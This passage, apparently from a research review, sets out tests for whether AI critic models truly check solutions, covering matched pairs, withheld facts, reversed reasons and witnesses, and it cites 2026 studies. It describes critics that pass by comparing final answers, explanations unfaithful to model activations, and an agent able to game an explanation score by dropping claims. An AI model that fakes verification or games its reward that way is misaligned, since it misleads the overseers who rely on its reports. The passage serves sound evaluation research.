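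The tester should also make harmless edits, such as renaming a variable, to see whether the verdict stays the same. Otherwise a critic that reacts to any change could seem to be checking. Edits can also leave traces, as OpenAI's researchers feared with planted bugs.

A critic can pass a test by solving the problem on its own and comparing final answers, without reading the steps. The verifier that marked the last line of the solution about John and Jim as wrong would pass this way. The tester can catch this by planting an error that leaves the final answer right, or by requiring the critic to name the faulty step.

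*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tests a judge that evaluates explanations of security flaws in code. No labelled collection of reasoning errors existed, so the researchers inserted known errors into valid explanations.

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show how a matched-pair test can go wrong. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simple theorems with candidate proofs and short explanations in words. Lean, a program that checks proofs, supplied the correct verdicts. A classifier then predicted Lean's verdict from the model's internal activations over the explanation. When one line of a proof changed, the classifier's prediction changed correctly every time.

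When proofs were paired with explanations written for the opposite verdict, the classifier followed the explanation 100% of the time and the proof 1%. The explanations in the original pairs had presumably changed along with the proofs, so the classifier could pass without using the proof. A critic taking this test should therefore write its own critique of each version.

### Removing the deciding fact

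Suppose a geometry problem says that A, B and C lie on a line, with AB = 5 and BC = 3, and a solution concludes that AC = 8. The conclusion is right if B is between A and C, but if C is between A and B, then AC = 2. A critic that isn't given the order of the points should withhold its verdict.

The tester gives the critic three versions of the problem: one that puts B in the middle, one that puts C in the middle, and one that omits the order. A critic that checks should approve the solution for the first version, reject it for the second, and withhold a verdict for the third. A critic that imitates an informed teacher will probably give a verdict on all three, because its teacher never had to withhold one.

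*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) provides evidence of this kind, although it was not designed as such a test. GPT-5.4 reviewed 390 geometry solutions using a written description of each diagram, without knowing which answers were correct. It could label a solution supported, refuted or, if the description was insufficient, uncertain. It refuted 376 solutions, supported 12 and called only two uncertain. About 12% of the refutations depended on facts the description did not determine, such as the order of points on an arc. If that share applies to all 376, the critic arguably should have answered "uncertain" in about 45 of them.

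Some of those refutations are defensible, however, because the critic had to judge whether the given facts supported each step. A step that assumes an unstated order is unsupported even if the diagram would show it to be true. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but only eight of those were refutations. Nobody restored the missing facts to see whether the verdicts changed, which would have shown whether the refutations were due to the missing facts or to the solutions themselves.

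A critic could also pass by being vague whenever a problem looks incomplete. To detect this, the tester can also try removing only an irrelevant fact, which shouldn't stop the critic from giving a verdict. When the tester removes the deciding fact, it must be impossible to infer from the rest of the problem. If the problem still says elsewhere that AC is longer than AB, the critic can work out the order.

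Asking the critic what is missing makes the test stricter. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a critic claim that a question is badly posed only if the critic demonstrates the problem, for example by giving two incompatible interpretations. The test could likewise require a critic that withholds its verdict on AC to give both possible orders and the length that follows from each.

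Some systems that abstain do not address missing facts. Yang, Guo and colleagues withhold an answer when too few critiques approve the solutions that reached it. A critic that confidently rejected those solutions for being short would trigger the same abstention as one that found its evidence insufficient.

### Changing the stated reason

A critic may write a sensible reason that has no influence on its verdict. To check for this, the tester stops the critique just before the verdict, reverses the reason and lets the critic finish. For example, the critique of the derivative solution might say that $3x^2$ differentiates to $6x$, so the first line is wrong. The altered version would say that $3x^2$ differentiates to $3x$, so the first line is right.

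If the verdict depends on the reason, the critic should now either approve the solution or correct the false statement in writing. If the critic chose "wrong" because the solution was short, it may write "wrong" again, contradicting the reason above it.

Ananthula and Kumarappan found this kind of disconnection in a small artificial task. An ordinary model always made the correct final claim, but a classifier could recover that claim from the activations over its explanation only about 5% of the time. The model had learned to reach the claim without using the explanation. They then trained other models so that a classifier could recover the claim from the explanation's activations. When they replaced those activations with activations from another example, the final claim changed in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for the ordinary model.

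A model's explanation can be false even when its activations contain the right information. In an experiment with computer code, a classifier recovered facts about each program from the activations over the explanation with 98.6% success, but the explanations described other programs. For a standard sorting function, the model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, then wrote that the function adds up a list in a single pass. Its explanations gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

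The training data deliberately paired programs with unrelated explanations, so false explanations were to be expected. The experiment still shows that a developer who finds the right verdict in the activations that produced a critique can't conclude that the critique is true.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a critic can pass by guessing. Suppose a critic guesses that the error is in step 3 and rejects the solution because of that guess. If the tester changes the reason, the verdict will change too, even though the reason didn't come from the solution. Only a change to the solution, as in the matched-pair test, can reveal that the critic was guessing.

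The tester can also check by experiment whether the reasons in some critiques are true. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine-learning programs and explains its choices. When the agent said that an input feature was important, they removed the feature, retrained and measured how much performance dropped. The explanation's score was the average drop across its claims. A tester could similarly remove the component that the critic of research ideas credits for an improvement. This would show whether the reason is true, but not whether the critic used it.

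Using this score as a training reward would be risky, because an agent that makes eight claims, only four of which matter, could double its basic score by leaving out the other four. Lee and colleagues found that the agent could shorten its list when told to, but did not do so just because the score was part of its objective. When the agent could test claims before submitting them, it made fewer claims and a larger share passed on four of the six tasks. Its explanations also tended to score lower on held-out data, although this may be partly due to how the score treats small programs. The study used one model and three runs of each condition. Still, a tester should count a critic's claims as well as the share that pass, and should prevent the critic from testing claims before submitting them.

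### Asking for a witness

A witness is evidence of an error that someone else can confirm without reviewing the whole solution. Marro and colleagues give counterexamples and failing tests as examples. For the derivative problem, a critic could point out that $3x^2+2x-5$ is 11 at $x=2$ and 11.1403 at $x=2.01$. The slope between those points is about 14, so the answer of 8 must be wrong.

The tester has the critic support every rejection with a witness, such as an input and the output the program supposedly produces, and then checks the witness independently. A critic that found the error should usually be able to supply a correct witness. An imitator can copy the form of a witness, but the program will often produce a different output when the tester runs it.

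Marro and colleagues used this idea in a protocol for comparing models. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's, and tried to prove the answers wrong. An answer counted as correct if no critique of it held up. Other models ruled on each critique, and people with advanced degrees decided when those models disagreed. Confirming an error seems much easier than solving the problem. When a weak model such as GPT-3.5 made the rulings instead of people, the final ranking hardly changed, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.

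The lack of a witness doesn't prove that an answer is right. A stronger model examined 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 of them. At least one answer in each of those 160 pairs must have been wrong.

A correct program can also fail a test because the test is wrong. In BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, one function had to return a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last days. For January 1 to January 10 that means ten entries, but the test expected nine. A critic could truthfully say that a program failed this test even though the program was correct. Elasky and colleagues had language models review all 1,140 tasks, and the models found problems with the instructions or tests in 57% of them.

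Tests that models write for themselves have similar faults. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 checking programs that together rejected valid solutions 119 times. It selected these programs because they had failed, so the numbers do not show how common such faults are. Some programs accepted only one format where the task allowed several. For half of the programs, the model had tried out its checks only on solutions that the faulty rule allowed, so these trials did not reveal the fault. A witness should therefore include the requirement that the work violates, as well as the test result.

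A critic might also find inputs that expose bugs without reading the program, since many faulty programs fail on an empty list or on zero. The tester can check for this by running every program on the same few inputs. If those inputs expose as many bugs as the critic's own, the critic may have learned only which inputs tend to cause trouble.

### Tests on critics with better-informed teachers

Researchers have come closest to running the witness test on critics taught with privileged information. Bottman and Oblomkov's model learned from inputs known to make programs fail, and when it correctly flagged a new program as buggy, it could usually supply an input that made that program fail. Tang and colleagues required their mathematics critic to supply a correction that reached the right answer. Such a correction is weaker evidence than a witness, because a critic can solve a problem without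 understanding the mistake in someone else's solution.

The other three tests do not appear to have been run on such critics. The critic in the geometry audit and the judges in the debates were given instructions but no training from an informed teacher. The Lean experiment used template explanations chosen to fit the known verdict, much as an informed teacher's would, but the classifier read explanations supplied to it and the model did not write its own critiques. Experiments that give a teacher the solution to a different problem test what the solution adds to training, not how the student reaches a particular verdict.

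Some of the critics needed for a direct comparison already exist. Rahman and colleagues trained one set with a teacher that knew the final answer and another with a teacher that didn't. Testing both sets on the same matched pairs would show whether the critics whose teacher knew the answer are less likely to change their verdicts when someone corrects the faulty step.
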